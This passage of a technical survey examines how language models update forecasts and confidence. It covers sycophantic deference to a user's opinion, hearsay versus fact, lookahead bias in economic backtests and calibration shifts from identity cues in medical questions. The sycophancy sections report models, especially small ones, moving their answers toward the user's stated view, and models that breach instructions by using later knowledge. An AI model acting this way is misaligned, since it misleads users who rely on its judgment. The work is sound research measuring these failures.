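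Results on real data are similar. *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?* (Chen, Green and colleagues, 2025) found that language models extrapolate recent stock returns, although the returns of individual stocks tend to reverse. Gao and colleagues found that Qwen3-32B's forecast rose by 0.394 points for each point of the previous month's return. After fine-tuning on actual returns, the model's forecast fell by 0.120 points for each point of the previous month's return.

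Models may instead update too little on text. Yuan, Ding and Vlachos (2025), in *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?*, gave small open models a Metaculus question, first alone and then with a news item, and compared the change in the models' forecasts with the change in the human forecasters' average. Across 1,613 pairs of questions and news items, the models' forecasts moved much less than the humans'. But the human average reflected everything that happened between the two dates, while the models were given only one snippet, so a smaller change could be the right response.

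### A user's opinion as evidence

The Martingale Score can miss sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with their users. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew a version of GPT-4o for being too sycophantic. He and colleagues had tested that version shortly before, and its slope on r/ChangeMyView was 0.070, compared with 0.067 for its replacement, though the prompts differed somewhat. The regression had no variable for the user's opinion, which is what a sycophantic model responds to.

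An opinion is also a harder case than a name, because a user who says that a negotiation will succeed may know something about it. Ignoring the opinion could waste information, so the researcher needs a standard for how far it should move the model's forecast.

Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025), in *BASIL*, took the standard from the model's own probabilities. They asked for the probability of an outcome $X$ (the prior), the probability of some evidence $E$ if $X$ is true, and its probability if $X$ is false. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that the model should state once it knows $E$:

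$$P^*(X \mid E) = \frac{P(E \mid X)\,P(X)}{P(E \mid X)\,P(X) + P(E \mid \text{not } X)\,(1 - P(X))}.$$

Suppose a model gives a negotiation a 40% chance of ending in a deal. It puts the chance that both sides offer a compromise at 60% if there will be a deal and at 30% if not. After learning of the compromise offers, it should say

$$\frac{0.6 \times 0.4}{0.6 \times 0.4 + 0.3 \times 0.6} = \frac{0.24}{0.42} \approx 57\%.$$

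Atwell and colleagues asked for the actual updated probability in three ways. The first prompt supplied only the evidence ("Suppose we know that ..."). In the second, a third party with a common first name believed in the outcome because of the evidence. In the third, the user did ("I believe ... because ..."). Suppose the Bayesian answer is 57% and the model answers 60%, 64% and 70%. Its distance from the Bayesian answer grows from 3 to 7 to 13 points, and the last two answers differ by 0.27 in log-odds.

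The 13-point difference is not necessarily a mistake, because the Bayesian answer of 57% uses the compromise offers but ignores the user's opinion. If users predict a deal in 70% of the cases that end in one and in 40% of those that don't, the opinion multiplies the odds of a deal by 1.75, raising them from 4 to 3 to 7 to 3, or 70%. For a full test, the researcher would also have to ask the model how likely the user is to hold this opinion if $X$ is true and if it is false.

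The comparison with the third party is more convincing. Unless there is reason to think the user is better informed than a stranger, the same opinion, held for the same reason, should have the same effect whichever of them holds it. Atwell and colleagues measured the effects on three tasks: predicting how conversations end, judging whether actions are moral, and judging whether behavior is socially acceptable. The first two columns of numbers are average changes in log-odds.

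| Model | Third party's opinion | Extra effect if the opinion is the user's | What the extra effect does to 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.083 | 0.069 | 52% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.323 | 0.075 | 52% |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 0.183 | 0.201 | 55% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.264 | 0.351 | 59% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.079 | 0.624 | 65% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | −0.042 | 1.163 | 76% |

The extra effect was significant for every model, but for the two commercial models it was small. Most of GPT-4o mini's shift also occurred with a stranger's opinion, so a study without that condition would have overstated its sycophancy about fivefold. The very large effects were in the smallest models. (Log-odds can make small changes look large, since a move from 1% to 3% counts as 1.12.)

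The results on Bayesian error are harder to use. Even without a user's opinion, the models' answers were typically 20 to 45 points away from the Bayesian ones, and adding the opinion changed this error by between −3 and +6 points. When the opinion pulled a model's answer upwards, Atwell and colleagues found that the error rose if the answer had been too high before and fell if it had been too low. This split is little evidence of how models reason, because it follows from arithmetic. Raising an answer that was already too high must increase its error, and raising one that was too low must reduce it unless it overshoots.

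They also fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B on its most Bayesian answers, using the same target whoever held the opinion. The extra effect of the user's opinion fell from 1.163 to 0.120, while the effect of the third party's rose from −0.042 to 0.657. The model still followed opinions, but it treated the user's much more like anyone else's. This is progress if the aim is to remove irrelevant context, although a stranger's unsupported opinion probably doesn't deserve so much weight.

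### Facts presented as hearsay

BASIL's prompts also differ in how they present the evidence. The first presents it as known, while the other two present it as a reason that somebody gives. *Hearsay or Fact?* (Jhang, 2026) isolated this difference. Each item described an everyday scene and a statement about it, then added a sentence that made the statement more or less likely. For example, wet ground and open umbrellas suggest rain, but a water festival nearby makes rain less likely. The added sentence began with either "Here is something else you learned" or "Someone said that". Jhang asked for each probability in a separate call so that later information couldn't affect the prior.

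In all 15 combinations of model and settings, known facts moved the probability in the right direction, by 16 to 29 points on average. Hearsay had a significantly smaller effect in 13 of them, after correction for four tests per combination. The reduction in those 13 was between 2.0 and 8.9 points. These are the average changes for five of the models, in percentage points:

| Model | Opposing fact | Opposing hearsay | Supporting fact | Supporting hearsay |
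|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-6.1-sol | −24.7 | −16.5 | +25.9 | +23.3 |
| claude-sonnet-5.5 | −18.6 | −13.9 | +25.4 | +24.0 |
| gemini-3.8-flash (high effort) | −28.7 | −23.5 | +27.9 | +24.9 |
| gpt-oss-120b | −17.3 | −17.2 | +17.8 | +16.1 |
| OLMo-2 7B | −25.6 | −25.7 | +14.4 | +4.7 |

A smaller response to hearsay is reasonable, because the speaker may be wrong. Suppose a fact is three times as likely if the statement is true (60% against 20%), so learning it raises the probability of the statement from 50% to 75%. Now suppose we only hear the fact from a speaker who would assert it 90% of the time if the fact were true and 10% of the time if it were false. The speaker's report is 58% likely if the statement is true and 26% likely if it is false, so it raises the probability of the statement to 69%, a change of 19 points instead of 25. For gpt-6.1-sol, the average change fell from 25.3 points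 to 19.9, about what a speaker of this reliability would justify.

Jhang makes no claim about how far each sentence should move the probability, since the data record only the direction. The three top models in the table discounted opposing hearsay more than supporting hearsay. This could be a bias towards the first impression, or it could be sensible if the opposing sentences were more surprising, because surprising reports are more often false.

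Hearsay also made changes in the wrong direction more common. Their share rose from 9.2% to 11.7% for gpt-6.1-sol and from 16.3% to 22.1% for OLMo-2. Jhang concludes that the wording affects the direction of the change as well as its size. But random variation between answers may explain part of the increase, because it reverses a small change more easily than a large one.

These results suggest that BASIL's prompts weaken the evidence at the same time as they add the opinion, because they stop presenting the evidence as known and present it as somebody's stated reason. If so, the total shift from the first prompt to the third understates the effect of the user's opinion. The weakening would also help explain why a third party's opinion had small negative effects on the two Llama models. Comparing the user with the third party avoids the problem because both prompts present the evidence as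 somebody's reason.

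## Economic forecasts that draw on the date or on known outcomes

Researchers often evaluate a forecasting model with a backtest, in which the model forecasts a past event as if it had not happened yet. A language model that forecasts "as of" November 2008 may have been trained on thousands of articles about 2009. If it uses them, its forecast depends on information that nobody had at the time. Economists call this lookahead bias, and it makes the backtest overstate how well the model will forecast future events.

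An ordinary efficiency test is a poor way to detect a model's memory of outcomes, because that memory makes the errors smaller. A model that remembered every outcome perfectly would make no errors and pass. Economists have therefore developed tests that measure the model's memory separately, change the date in the prompt, or look for traces of later events.

### Measuring what the model remembers

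Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, begin with two prompts about the same event. On July 28, 2020, Kodak announced a \$765 million government loan to make drug ingredients, and the next day its shares rose by as much as 318%. The forecast prompt gives the headline and asks whether the news is good, bad or neutral for the share price. The recall query gives only the company's name, its ticker symbol and the next trading day, and asks whether the price went up or down that day, with "unknown" as a third option. Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, assigned a probability of about 0.9999 to "up".

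The Lookahead Propensity (LAP) is the total probability of the two definite answers:

$$\text{LAP} = P(\text{up}) + P(\text{down}).$$

The score averaged 0.41 for headlines from 2012 to 2023. For headlines from 2024, after the model's training data ended, the highest of 7,806 scores was below 0.0001. This drop is strong evidence that the score reflects what was in the training data.

A high score only means that the model commits to an answer, which may be wrong. Gao and colleagues tested whether the answers were right by regressing returns on the recalled direction, $P(\text{up}) - P(\text{down})$. The coefficient was 0.306 percentage points ($t = 3.59$) in the half of the data with higher scores and indistinguishable from zero in the other half. So the model recalls something, but not reliably. Half of the returns were gains or losses of more than about one point, and a fifth were of more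 than 2.6 points, so the average size was at least 0.8 points. If the model recalls large moves at least as well as small ones, a coefficient of 0.306 means that it had the direction right at most about two thirds of the time.

### From memory to the forecast

A model can remember an outcome without using it in a forecast. To test whether it does, Gao and colleagues regress the outcome $Y$ on the forecast $F$, the score and the product of the two:

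$$Y = \beta_1 F + \beta_2\,\text{LAP} + \beta_3\,(F \times \text{LAP}) + u.$$

Here $\beta_1$ measures how strongly forecasts are linked to outcomes when the model remembers nothing, and $\beta_3$ measures how much stronger that link is when the model remembers a lot. A positive $\beta_3$ indicates contamination.

The reasoning starts from an outcome that consists of a predictable part $\mu$ and a surprise $\varepsilon$. An honest forecast is $\mu$. A contaminated forecast also contains some of the surprise:

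$$F = \mu + \gamma L\,\varepsilon,$$

where $L$ is how much the model remembers about the event, measured by LAP, and $\gamma$ is how much of this memory gets into forecasts. Among events with the same $L$, the slope of outcomes on forecasts is

$$\frac{\sigma_\mu^2 + \gamma L\,\sigma_\varepsilon^2}{\sigma_\mu^2 + \gamma^2 L^2\,\sigma_\varepsilon^2}.$$

The slope is 1 without contamination, whatever the level of memory, but rises above 1 with partial contamination because the forecast includes only part of the surprise. If the predictable part of the outcome and the surprise have equal variance, and a fifth of the surprise leaks into the forecast, the slope is 1.15.

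In this example, the slope peaks at 1.21 when about 41% of the surprise leaks, then falls back to 1 when everything leaks and the forecast equals the outcome. Jingyu He (2026), in *Discussion of A Test of Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, points out that a perfect leak can therefore give an interaction of zero. Gao and colleagues assume that this case doesn't occur and that the slope never falls as memory increases. The second assumption would be hard to meet for a numerical forecast of stock returns, because returns are almost all surprise. If the surprise has 100 times the variance of the predictable part, the slope peaks when only 9% leaks.

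The problem is smaller in practice because the forecasts in their applications are labels, scored −1 for bad, 0 for neutral and +1 for good, which don't scale with the size of the outcome. If the model's memory of outcomes makes more of the labels correct, the slope gets steeper, and a perfect leak would give a slope of at least 0.8 points.

### Headlines and earnings calls

In the first application, the model labels Bloomberg headlines, and the outcome is the company's return on the next trading day. In the second, the model reads the first 1,000 words of the transcript of an earnings call, where managers discuss results with investors, and rates the company's investment plans from −1 (a significant decrease) to +1 (a significant increase). The outcome is capital expenditure two quarters later, as a percentage of the company's assets. The main regressions include a constant for each firm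 and for each period.

| | Headlines and returns | Earnings calls and investment |
|---|---|---|
| Observations | 91,357 | 106,994 |
| Average LAP | 0.414 | 0.028 |
| Effect of the forecast, ignoring LAP | 0.209 | 0.547 |
| Effect of the forecast at LAP = 0 | 0.141 | 0.534 |
| Interaction | 0.162 ($t = 3.64$) | 0.512 ($t = 2.01$) |
| Effect of the forecast after the training cutoff | 0.436 | 0.230 |
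| Interaction after the cutoff | $t = 1.06$ | $t = 1.35$ |

The effect of a headline label more than doubles, from 0.141 points when the model recalls nothing to 0.303 when it is sure of an answer. At the average score, memory would account for 0.067 of the 0.209 points, or about a third of the apparent forecasting ability. In the earnings calls it would account for less than 3%, because the model rarely claims to remember a company's investment. (The 12% that Gao and colleagues report is the effect of raising the score by one standard deviation.)

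They also repeated the regressions on events after the training cutoff, where the interaction should vanish. It was no longer significant, but this check is weak because the scores hardly varied after the cutoff. The standard error of the headline interaction was about 9,600, compared with an estimate of 0.162 before the cutoff, so no plausible effect could have been significant.

The check therefore can't rule out that LAP measures something other than memory. Jingyu He suggests that high scores may simply reflect prominent companies and dramatic dates. The average score for headlines peaked at 0.88 in 2020, when the pandemic made share prices volatile. If good news moves prices twice as much on volatile days, the slope doubles on those days even without any memory of the outcomes. A constant for each date removes that day's average return but doesn't adjust for how much prices move. The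 slope does vary for reasons other than memory, since it was 0.436 in 2024, when memory could not have affected it.

In the earnings data, the recalled direction still predicted investment after the cutoff ($t = 2.98$), even though the model can't have remembered those outcomes and typically gave the two definite answers a combined probability of about one in ten million. The regression compared companies with others in the same industry, not with their own past, so these tiny probabilities may have reflected what kind of company each one was.

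Jingyu He proposes two remedies. One is to repeat the regression with scores for the wrong company or the wrong date, which should give no interaction. The other is to make each forecast twice, with and without the company's identity, and check whether the difference leans in the direction the model recalls. The second test is more direct, and volatile returns can't distort it because it doesn't use returns.

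Another way to isolate the effect of memory is to train models only on text up to a given date, as Yan, Tang and colleagues (2026) did in *DatedGPT*. They split the forecasts of a model with later training data into two parts, the forecast of an earlier version and a remainder. In the versions trained to follow instructions, the remainder strongly predicted stock returns ($t = 10.65$), which is good evidence that later text improves a backtest. But such models are generally far smaller than the leading ones, where the effect may differ in size.

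### The same economy in 2005 and 2030

*Fake Date Tests* (Eliseev and Seleznev, 2026) gives a model the same economic figures under two dates, a method that requires neither outcomes nor a measure of memory. One prompt gives the date as May 15, 2005, the Federal Reserve's interest rate as 3.0%, growth as 3.6% and inflation as 3.5%, and asks for the interest rate a year later. The other gives the same figures but the date February 15, 2030. Both instruct the model to use no knowledge from after May 15, 2002, apart from the figures in the prompt. A model that follows this instruction can use only those figures and its general knowledge of economics, so its forecasts should have the same distribution under both dates.

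This first fake date test rests on two assumptions. The first, which the test is meant to check, is that the model uses nothing from after the stated cutoff except the supplied figures. The second is that the date makes no difference to such a model's forecasts once it is far enough from the cutoff. Eliseev and Seleznev chose a gap of three years so that the model's knowledge of conditions in 2002 would hardly matter for a forecast made in 2005.

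The second test moves the cutoff to the forecast date, so the model may use everything up to May 15, 2005. This introduces context bias, to use the paper's term. A model's training data contains a great deal about 2005 that isn't in the prompt, such as what policymakers were saying, and the model can legitimately use it. But the training data will contain much less about the period after the model's release, when people use it for real forecasts, so the backtest still overstates how well it will perform. If a model passes the first test and fails the second, context bias is the likely reason. If it fails both, either bias could be responsible.

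Kimi-K2 Instruct, Qwen3 Instruct and DeepSeek-V3.1 all failed both tests. For each of 80 quarterly dates from 2005 to 2025, Eliseev and Seleznev drew 100 forecasts of interest rates, inflation and growth under the real date and 100 under the fake one. They compared whole distributions, which can reveal a difference even when the averages match. After a Bonferroni correction for the 80 dates, they rejected the hypothesis that the two distributions were equal for every model and variable. A difference on one date is enough for a rejection, but the forecasts differed visibly on many dates, especially around the financial crisis and the pandemic.

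The second assumption doesn't hold exactly. Eliseev and Seleznev tested it by setting the cutoff close to the models' release, so that there was little later knowledge to leak, and moving the forecast date as far as 2035. The forecasts changed somewhat more than chance would explain. Qwen3's growth forecasts also varied with the month, and the fake date was always in February. When they instead compared each real date with the same month of 2030, large differences remained.

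The models' explanations show where some of the differences come from. All three models made lower forecasts from the November 2008 figures when given the real date, mostly because they took the figures as the start of a recession. Kimi-K2 often cited events from between the 2005 cutoff and the forecast date. This breaks the instruction, but a real forecaster in November 2008 would also have known about those events. Failing the first test therefore doesn't prove that a model used information from after the forecast date, which is what matters for a backtest. Qwen3 did cite later events in the second test, where its forecast dated August 2008 mentioned the sharp fall in oil prices in late 2008 and early 2009. Such references were rare, but a model can use later knowledge without mentioning it.

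A pass would not be conclusive either, because later knowledge could influence the forecasts under both dates equally.

### Next quarter's shock in this quarter's estimate

Three researchers, two of them at the Federal Reserve Board, looked for traces of the future in the model's errors. Crane, Karra and Soto (2025), in *Total Recall?*, asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet for the first published figure for GDP growth in each quarter, and told it to use no information from later quarters. If it complies, its error for one quarter should be unrelated to surprises in the next. They ran the regression

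$$y_t - \hat y_t = a + b\,(y_{t+1} - s_{t+1}) + \text{controls} + u,$$

where $y_t$ is actual growth, $\hat y_t$ the model's estimate and $s_{t+1}$ the forecast of next quarter's growth in the Survey of Professional Forecasters. If unexpectedly strong growth next quarter pulls up the estimate for this quarter, $b$ is negative.

Without controls, $b$ was close to zero. With controls for the survey forecast and for growth in the current and two previous quarters, it was −0.268 for 1960–1989 and −0.164 for 1990–2024 excluding 2020, both clearly significant. In the later period, a surprise of one percentage point was associated with an estimate for the previous quarter that was 0.16 points higher. Over the whole period including 2020, $b$ was −0.015 and not significant, perhaps because that year's extreme swings dominate the regression.

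The controls matter because the model's estimates are too smooth and tend to be too low in strong quarters. If strong quarters also tend to precede positive surprises, this underestimation hides the negative effect. The result still depends on the survey being close to efficient, but averaged forecasts tend to underreact to news, as Coibion and Gorodnichenko show. The survey also takes place mid-quarter, so some of the "future" surprise reflects news from the rest of that quarter. Crane and colleagues call their evidence preliminary, which seems right.

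A second kind of leak doesn't depend on the survey. Statistical agencies revise GDP figures, sometimes years later. When the model was asked for the first published figure, its estimates were best described as a mixture of about two thirds the first figure and one third the revised one. A forecaster simulated by this model therefore starts from better data than anybody had at the time.

### Simulated and real-time inflation forecasts

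The surest protection against lookahead bias is to ask about events that haven't happened yet. For *ChatMacro* (Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, 2026), Alam, Boyle and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo forecast US inflation every hour from May 2024 to June 2025, without internet access. They then used the same prompt with earlier dates to simulate forecasts from January 2019 to April 2024. Their benchmark was the Cleveland Fed's daily estimate of inflation in the current month.

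| Period | Type of forecast | Model's mean square error | Cleveland Fed's | Ratio | Model wrong about direction | Cleveland Fed wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jan 2019–Apr 2023 | Simulated | 0.217 | 0.098 | 2.2 | 24% | 18% |
| May 2023–Apr 2024 | Simulated, after probable cutoff | 0.230 | 0.018 | 12.8 | 67% | 8% |
| May 2024–Jun 2025 | Real time | 0.080 | 0.011 | 7.3 | 54% | 15% |

The model's error was smallest in real time because inflation had become much steadier. But it did far worse relative to the benchmark, and it got the direction of change wrong in more than half of the months. Its forecasts for the following year barely changed from one month to the next. Its performance relative to the benchmark had already begun to drop in the simulated forecasts after April 2023, when the training data probably ended (OpenAI has also given December 2023 as the date).

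This pattern doesn't prove that the earlier forecasts used known outcomes. A model without internet access also gets worse after its cutoff because its knowledge goes out of date, while the Cleveland Fed updates its estimate daily. More convincing evidence comes from forecasts dated May 2021, where the model put inflation in May 2022 at 8.6% in 17.5% of its answers. Inflation had not exceeded 5% in the previous ten years, and the actual figure was 8.53%.

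Outdated knowledge alone can look just like a leak. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, scored five leading models only on ForecastBench questions whose answers became known at least 30 days after each model's training cutoff. Four of the five still did significantly better on the older questions, by as much as 0.061 on the Brier score relative to the crowd's forecasts. Zhang and Stadie also prove that researchers cannot use any amount of such data to separate leakage from knowledge that fades with time unless they have an outside reference.

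One method is to look for a sudden jump in a model's errors at its training cutoff. Legitimate knowledge should fade gradually, while memory of outcomes stops at the cutoff, so a jump there points to leakage. Another method is to compare the model with one that has an earlier cutoff, which shows how much accuracy changes over the same questions without any leak. Zhang and Stadie applied these methods to five models that had seemed to do better before their cutoffs and found no significant leakage at the boundaries they tested. But the jump can be small even if older outcomes leak heavily, because training data covers the last months before a cutoff thinly. Crane and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet's errors for most series roughly doubled over the year before its cutoff.

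Even a faint memory of an outcome can distort a backtest. If that memory moves a model's forecast halfway to the outcome, the error halves and the Brier score for that question falls by three quarters.

### Applying the designs to names

An interaction test for a user's name would need a measure of exposure like LAP. For example, a researcher could give the model only a name and ask for the person's occupation, with "unknown" as an option. The probability of a definite answer measures how much the model associates with the name. If names change answers to unrelated questions, and change them more when this probability is high, the associations are a likely cause.

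This design has an advantage over the stock-return test because a researcher can assign names to questions at random, so high scores aren't tied to harder questions. A company's headlines, by contrast, come with their own dates and volatility. Well-known people still differ from unknown ones in nationality, profession and other ways, and a comparison with equally well-known people from other fields would help separate these influences. The scores also have to vary enough, or the test will be as uninformative as the one after the cutoff. Even with enough variation, an interaction is often hard to detect.

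A paired-prompt test needs no score, but the change in the prompt must be one that should not matter. Moving the date from May 2005 to February 2030 also changed the month, which affected Qwen3's forecasts. Replacing Anna with Ben changes the name's spelling and length as well as the user's apparent sex, which can matter for a question about the user's own health. A researcher can measure how much spelling and length matter by comparing several women's names with one another, as Eliseev and Seleznev did with future dates.

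## Medical and factual questions with identity details added: accuracy and calibration

Exam questions come with an answer key, so a researcher who adds an identity detail to them can run an outcome test and a paired-prompt test on the same data. In the Anna and Ben examples, $Y$ recorded whether a claim was true, which no prompt can change. In most studies of question answering, $Y$ is instead 1 if the model's own answer is correct, and $p$ is its confidence in that answer. An added detail can therefore change the confidence, the answer or both.

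### Three ways to measure confidence

The simplest way to measure a model's confidence is to ask it for a number. The preregistered study *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that current models' confidence exceeds their accuracy on average. Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025) note in *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* that the confidence models state mostly falls between 80% and 100%.

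Researchers can also read the probability that the model calculates for the next piece of text. On a multiple-choice question, this might be the probability of "B", or the probability of "true" after the prompt asks whether B is correct. Not every company gives outsiders access to these probabilities.

The third method is to ask the same question several times and see how often the answers agree. Testoni and Calixto (2026), in *Calibrated?*, asked each four-option question ten times and turned the answers into a score. If $f_k$ is the share of answers that choose option $k$, the score is

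$$s = 1 - \frac{-\sum_k f_k \ln f_k}{\ln 4}.$$

It is 1 if all the answers agree and 0 if they spread evenly over the four options. A split of eight to two gives 0.64.

This score isn't a probability, so calibration figures based on it partly reflect its formula. Suppose that when eight of ten answers agree, the majority is right 80% of the time. The share of answers that agree, 0.8, is then perfectly calibrated, but the score of 0.64 makes the model look underconfident by 16 points.

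Any of these measures may reflect something other than the chance of being right. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) splits the variation in each confidence measure between the answer's correctness and the model's decision, and finds that reported confidence depends more on the decision.

### Expected calibration error

Most calibration studies of language models report the expected calibration error (ECE). The researcher sorts the answers into bins by confidence, usually ten bins of equal width, and compares the average confidence with the share of correct answers in each:

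$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{n_m}{N}\,\lvert \text{accuracy}_m - \text{confidence}_m \rvert.$$

Here $n_m$ is the number of answers in bin $m$ and $N$ is the total. For example, a model might give 200 answers with three levels of confidence:

| Confidence | Answers | Correct | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 82% | 50 | 46 | 92% |
| 88% | 50 | 39 | 78% |
| 95% | 100 | 85 | 85% |

With ten bins, the first two rows share the bin from 80% to 90%. Their average confidence is 85% and 85 of the 100 answers are correct, so this bin adds nothing to the ECE. The bin from 90% to 100% has a gap of ten points and holds half of the answers, so the ECE is 0.05. With twenty bins, the same answers give an ECE of 0.10, because the first two rows fall into separate bins, each with a gap of ten points.

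The ECE also depends on the number of questions. It averages the absolute gaps between confidence and accuracy, so chance gaps in different bins don't cancel out. If 2,364 answers are spread evenly over ten bins and about three quarters are correct, a perfectly calibrated model will have an ECE of about 0.02. With 423 answers, it will be about 0.05. The model can therefore look worse calibrated for a smaller group of users just because there are fewer answers.

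Even a large, real change in the ECE is hard to interpret, because it can come from a change in accuracy or in confidence. *Mind the Confidence Gap* (Chhikara, 2025) tested GPT-4o on 4,326 short factual questions, first alone and then with four possible answers. The ECE fell from 0.450 to 0.037, while accuracy rose from 35% to 73%. The ECE can't be smaller than the gap between average confidence and accuracy, so average confidence was at most 80% before and at least about 70% afterwards. Confidence therefore fell by about ten points at most, and most of the improvement came from the extra correct answers.

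### One sentence about a patient

Testoni and Calixto took 2,364 questions about adult patients from a collection based on the United States medical licensing exam. They inserted "The patient identifies as heterosexual" or "The patient identifies as homosexual" just before the last sentence of each question. Other versions stated that the patient was Catholic, Muslim or atheist, or combined a religion with a sexual orientation. They left out questions that already mentioned religion or sexual orientation, and analyzed psychiatry questions separately.

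They tested nine models, including two trained on medical text. For accuracy they scored one of the ten answers to each question, chosen at random, and for the Brier score and ECE they scored the majority answer. These are the results for six of the models. Changes are measured from the original question and are in percentage points, except those in the Brier score, which are relative.

| Model | Accuracy | Change, "heterosexual" | Change, "homosexual" | Confidence, "homosexual" | Brier score, "homosexual" | ECE, "homosexual" |
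|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 55.6% | +0.7 | −0.3 | −1.3 | +3.7% | +1.9 |
| Qwen3 30B | 73.4% | −0.3 | −1.0 | −1.2 | +6.0% | +1.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 84.3% | −1.7 | −2.9 | −2.6 | +29.3% | +1.9 |
| OpenBioLLM 70B | 77.4% | −2.7 | −7.2 | −5.5 | +32.0% | +1.9 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 78.4% | −1.4 | −3.1 | −0.1 | +10.8% | +1.5 |
| GPT-5.1 | 89.2% | −0.8 | −1.4 | −1.3 | +6.0% | 0.0 |

Accuracy fell by an average of 2.7 points across the nine models when an added sentence said the patient was homosexual. It also fell by 1.2 points when the sentence said the patient was heterosexual, so nearly half of the loss may come from adding any such sentence. The remaining 1.5 points are the better estimate of the effect of the word "homosexual". This difference has the same sign in all nine models but is statistically significant by itself in only two, OpenBioLLM and GPT-4.1 mini.

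The size of the effect depends on the wording. When Testoni and Calixto put the trait into the opening phrase ("A 45-year-old patient who identifies as ..."), OpenBioLLM's accuracy loss for homosexual patients shrank from 7.2 points to 3.5. The loss was 6.4 points with "gay" in place of "homosexual". They also tested GPT-5.1 and two other models without the answer options. In that format, adding the trait lowered GPT-5.1's accuracy by 3.8 points for homosexual patients and 0.6 for heterosexual ones, a wider gap than in the multiple-choice version. Another model graded these free-text answers and agreed with a clinician on 89% of 82 sampled answers.

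Testoni and Calixto also argue that combining sexual orientation with religion often does more harm than the sum of their separate effects, but their accuracy figures give this little support. Accuracy fell by more than the sum of the separate changes in only eight of the 27 combinations of a model and a religion with "homosexual". For OpenBioLLM, adding a religion made the loss smaller. In their main table, they make 216 comparisons with the original questions at the 5% level, apparently without correcting for multiple tests, so about 11 could be significant by chance.

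### Is the sentence irrelevant?

The added sentence describes the patient, not the user, so it becomes part of the question. Sexual orientation is statistically linked to some illnesses, and a doctor might reasonably take it into account. In the experiment, however, it carries no information about the answer, because the researchers added it to every question.

A model could still have a reason to react to an identity detail. Exam writers seldom mention a detail without a purpose, and a model trained on many such questions may have learned to treat each detail as a clue. In one open-ended example, GPT-5.1 correctly attributed a patient's kidney failure to cirrhosis of the liver. With "homosexual" added, it switched to kidney disease caused by HIV, which nothing else in the case suggested, and its confidence stayed high. This habit might improve scores on a real exam, where the writer would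 have added the detail on purpose, but it would mislead in hospital notes, where such details appear for all sorts of reasons.

If models were following real medical associations, the effects of the two orientation sentences should differ most on questions about psychiatry and substance use, where research has documented differences in risk. The two sentences had broadly similar effects on the 423 questions in these areas, but a difference of one or two points could easily go undetected in a sample of that size.

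### Did confidence move, or accuracy?

The paper's abstract describes a "calibration crisis". Its evidence is mainly the Brier score, which also worsens when a model loses accuracy but stays perfectly calibrated. A model that is right 90% of the time and always reports 90% confidence scores 0.09. If both figures drop to 87%, it scores 0.113, an increase of 26%. Llama 3.1 70B lost about three points of accuracy and its Brier score rose by 29%, so lower accuracy alone could explain most of the rise. The ECE, a more specific measure of calibration, rose by an average of 1.6 points for homosexual patients and 0.5 for heterosexual ones. These increases are concerning but too small to call a crisis.

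The ECE has its own blind spot. Suppose a model is right 80% of the time and always reports 80%. An identity cue could then change it in several ways:

| Effect of the cue | Confidence with cue | Accuracy with cue | ECE with cue | $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 80% | 0 | 0 |
| Raises confidence | 90% | 80% | 0.10 | −0.81 |
| Lowers accuracy | 80% | 70% | 0.10 | −0.54 |
| Lowers both, accuracy more | 70% | 60% | 0.10 | −0.44 |
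| Lowers both equally | 70% | 70% | 0 | 0 |

Three different problems have the same ECE. In the last row, the ECE doesn't change, although the model gives worse answers when the question includes the cue.

The $c$ in the table comes from the logistic calibration regression with two extra terms for the cue:

$$\text{logit}\,P(Y=1) = a + b\,\text{logit}(p) + cZ + d\,\big(Z \times \text{logit}(p)\big).$$

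$Z$ is 1 for prompts with the cue and 0 for those without. The coefficient $c$ measures how much the cue changes how often the model is right at the same reported confidence. If $d$ is not zero, this difference varies with confidence, so the researcher should first subtract the average of $\text{logit}(p)$ from each value, which makes $c$ refer to a typical answer. A negative $d$ means the cue makes confidence a poorer guide to which answers are right. In the table, each model has only one level of confidence, so $b$ is set to 1 and $d$ to 0.

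The regression tests whether a given level of confidence still corresponds to the same accuracy after identity details are added. To show whether confidence, accuracy or both changed, the researcher also has to report the average change in each over the same questions. All three results need standard errors that account for each question appearing twice. With 2,364 questions, the regression could detect a shift of roughly three points in accuracy at a given confidence.

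We can use the published averages to roughly sort the medical results. GPT-4.1 mini is close to the third row because it lost 3.1 points of accuracy while its confidence hardly changed. GPT-5.1 is close to the last row because its accuracy and confidence both fell by about 1.3 points and its ECE stayed the same. OpenBioLLM lost more accuracy than confidence.

This sorting can't be exact, because the accuracy figures are based on single answers and the calibration figures on majority answers. GPT-4.1 mini's average confidence on the original questions was 13 points above its accuracy, but its ECE was only 9.8 points, which would be impossible if both were computed from the same answers. The majority answers must have been right more often than the single ones. A regression would have to use one kind of answer throughout. It would also have to handle questions on which all ten answers agree,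 since a confidence of 100% has infinite log-odds.

### The same answer from the model or from the user

In one experiment, accuracy couldn't change because the researchers chose the answers. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* put a question and a possible answer in the prompt, presenting the answer either as the model's own earlier message or as part of the user's. The model then rated how likely the answer was to be correct. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects, the researchers tested all four options for each question, so exactly a quarter of the answers were correct whether they were attributed to the model or the user.

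The six open models were more confident in an answer attributed to themselves. The average difference was 16 points when the researchers read the probability of "true", 18 when the model stated a percentage and 27 when it chose a phrase such as "somewhat high". GPT-5.2 showed the same pattern, with differences of 8, 11 and 22 points. The effect also appeared on math problems and questions without answer options.

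Taking into account who supplied the answer could be sensible in normal use, because the model chose its own answer for a reason. Here the researchers chose the answer, so the attribution is not evidence of whether it is correct. However, the two prompts differed in more than the attribution. For instance, in the percentage version, one asked about "your answer" and the other about "the answer".

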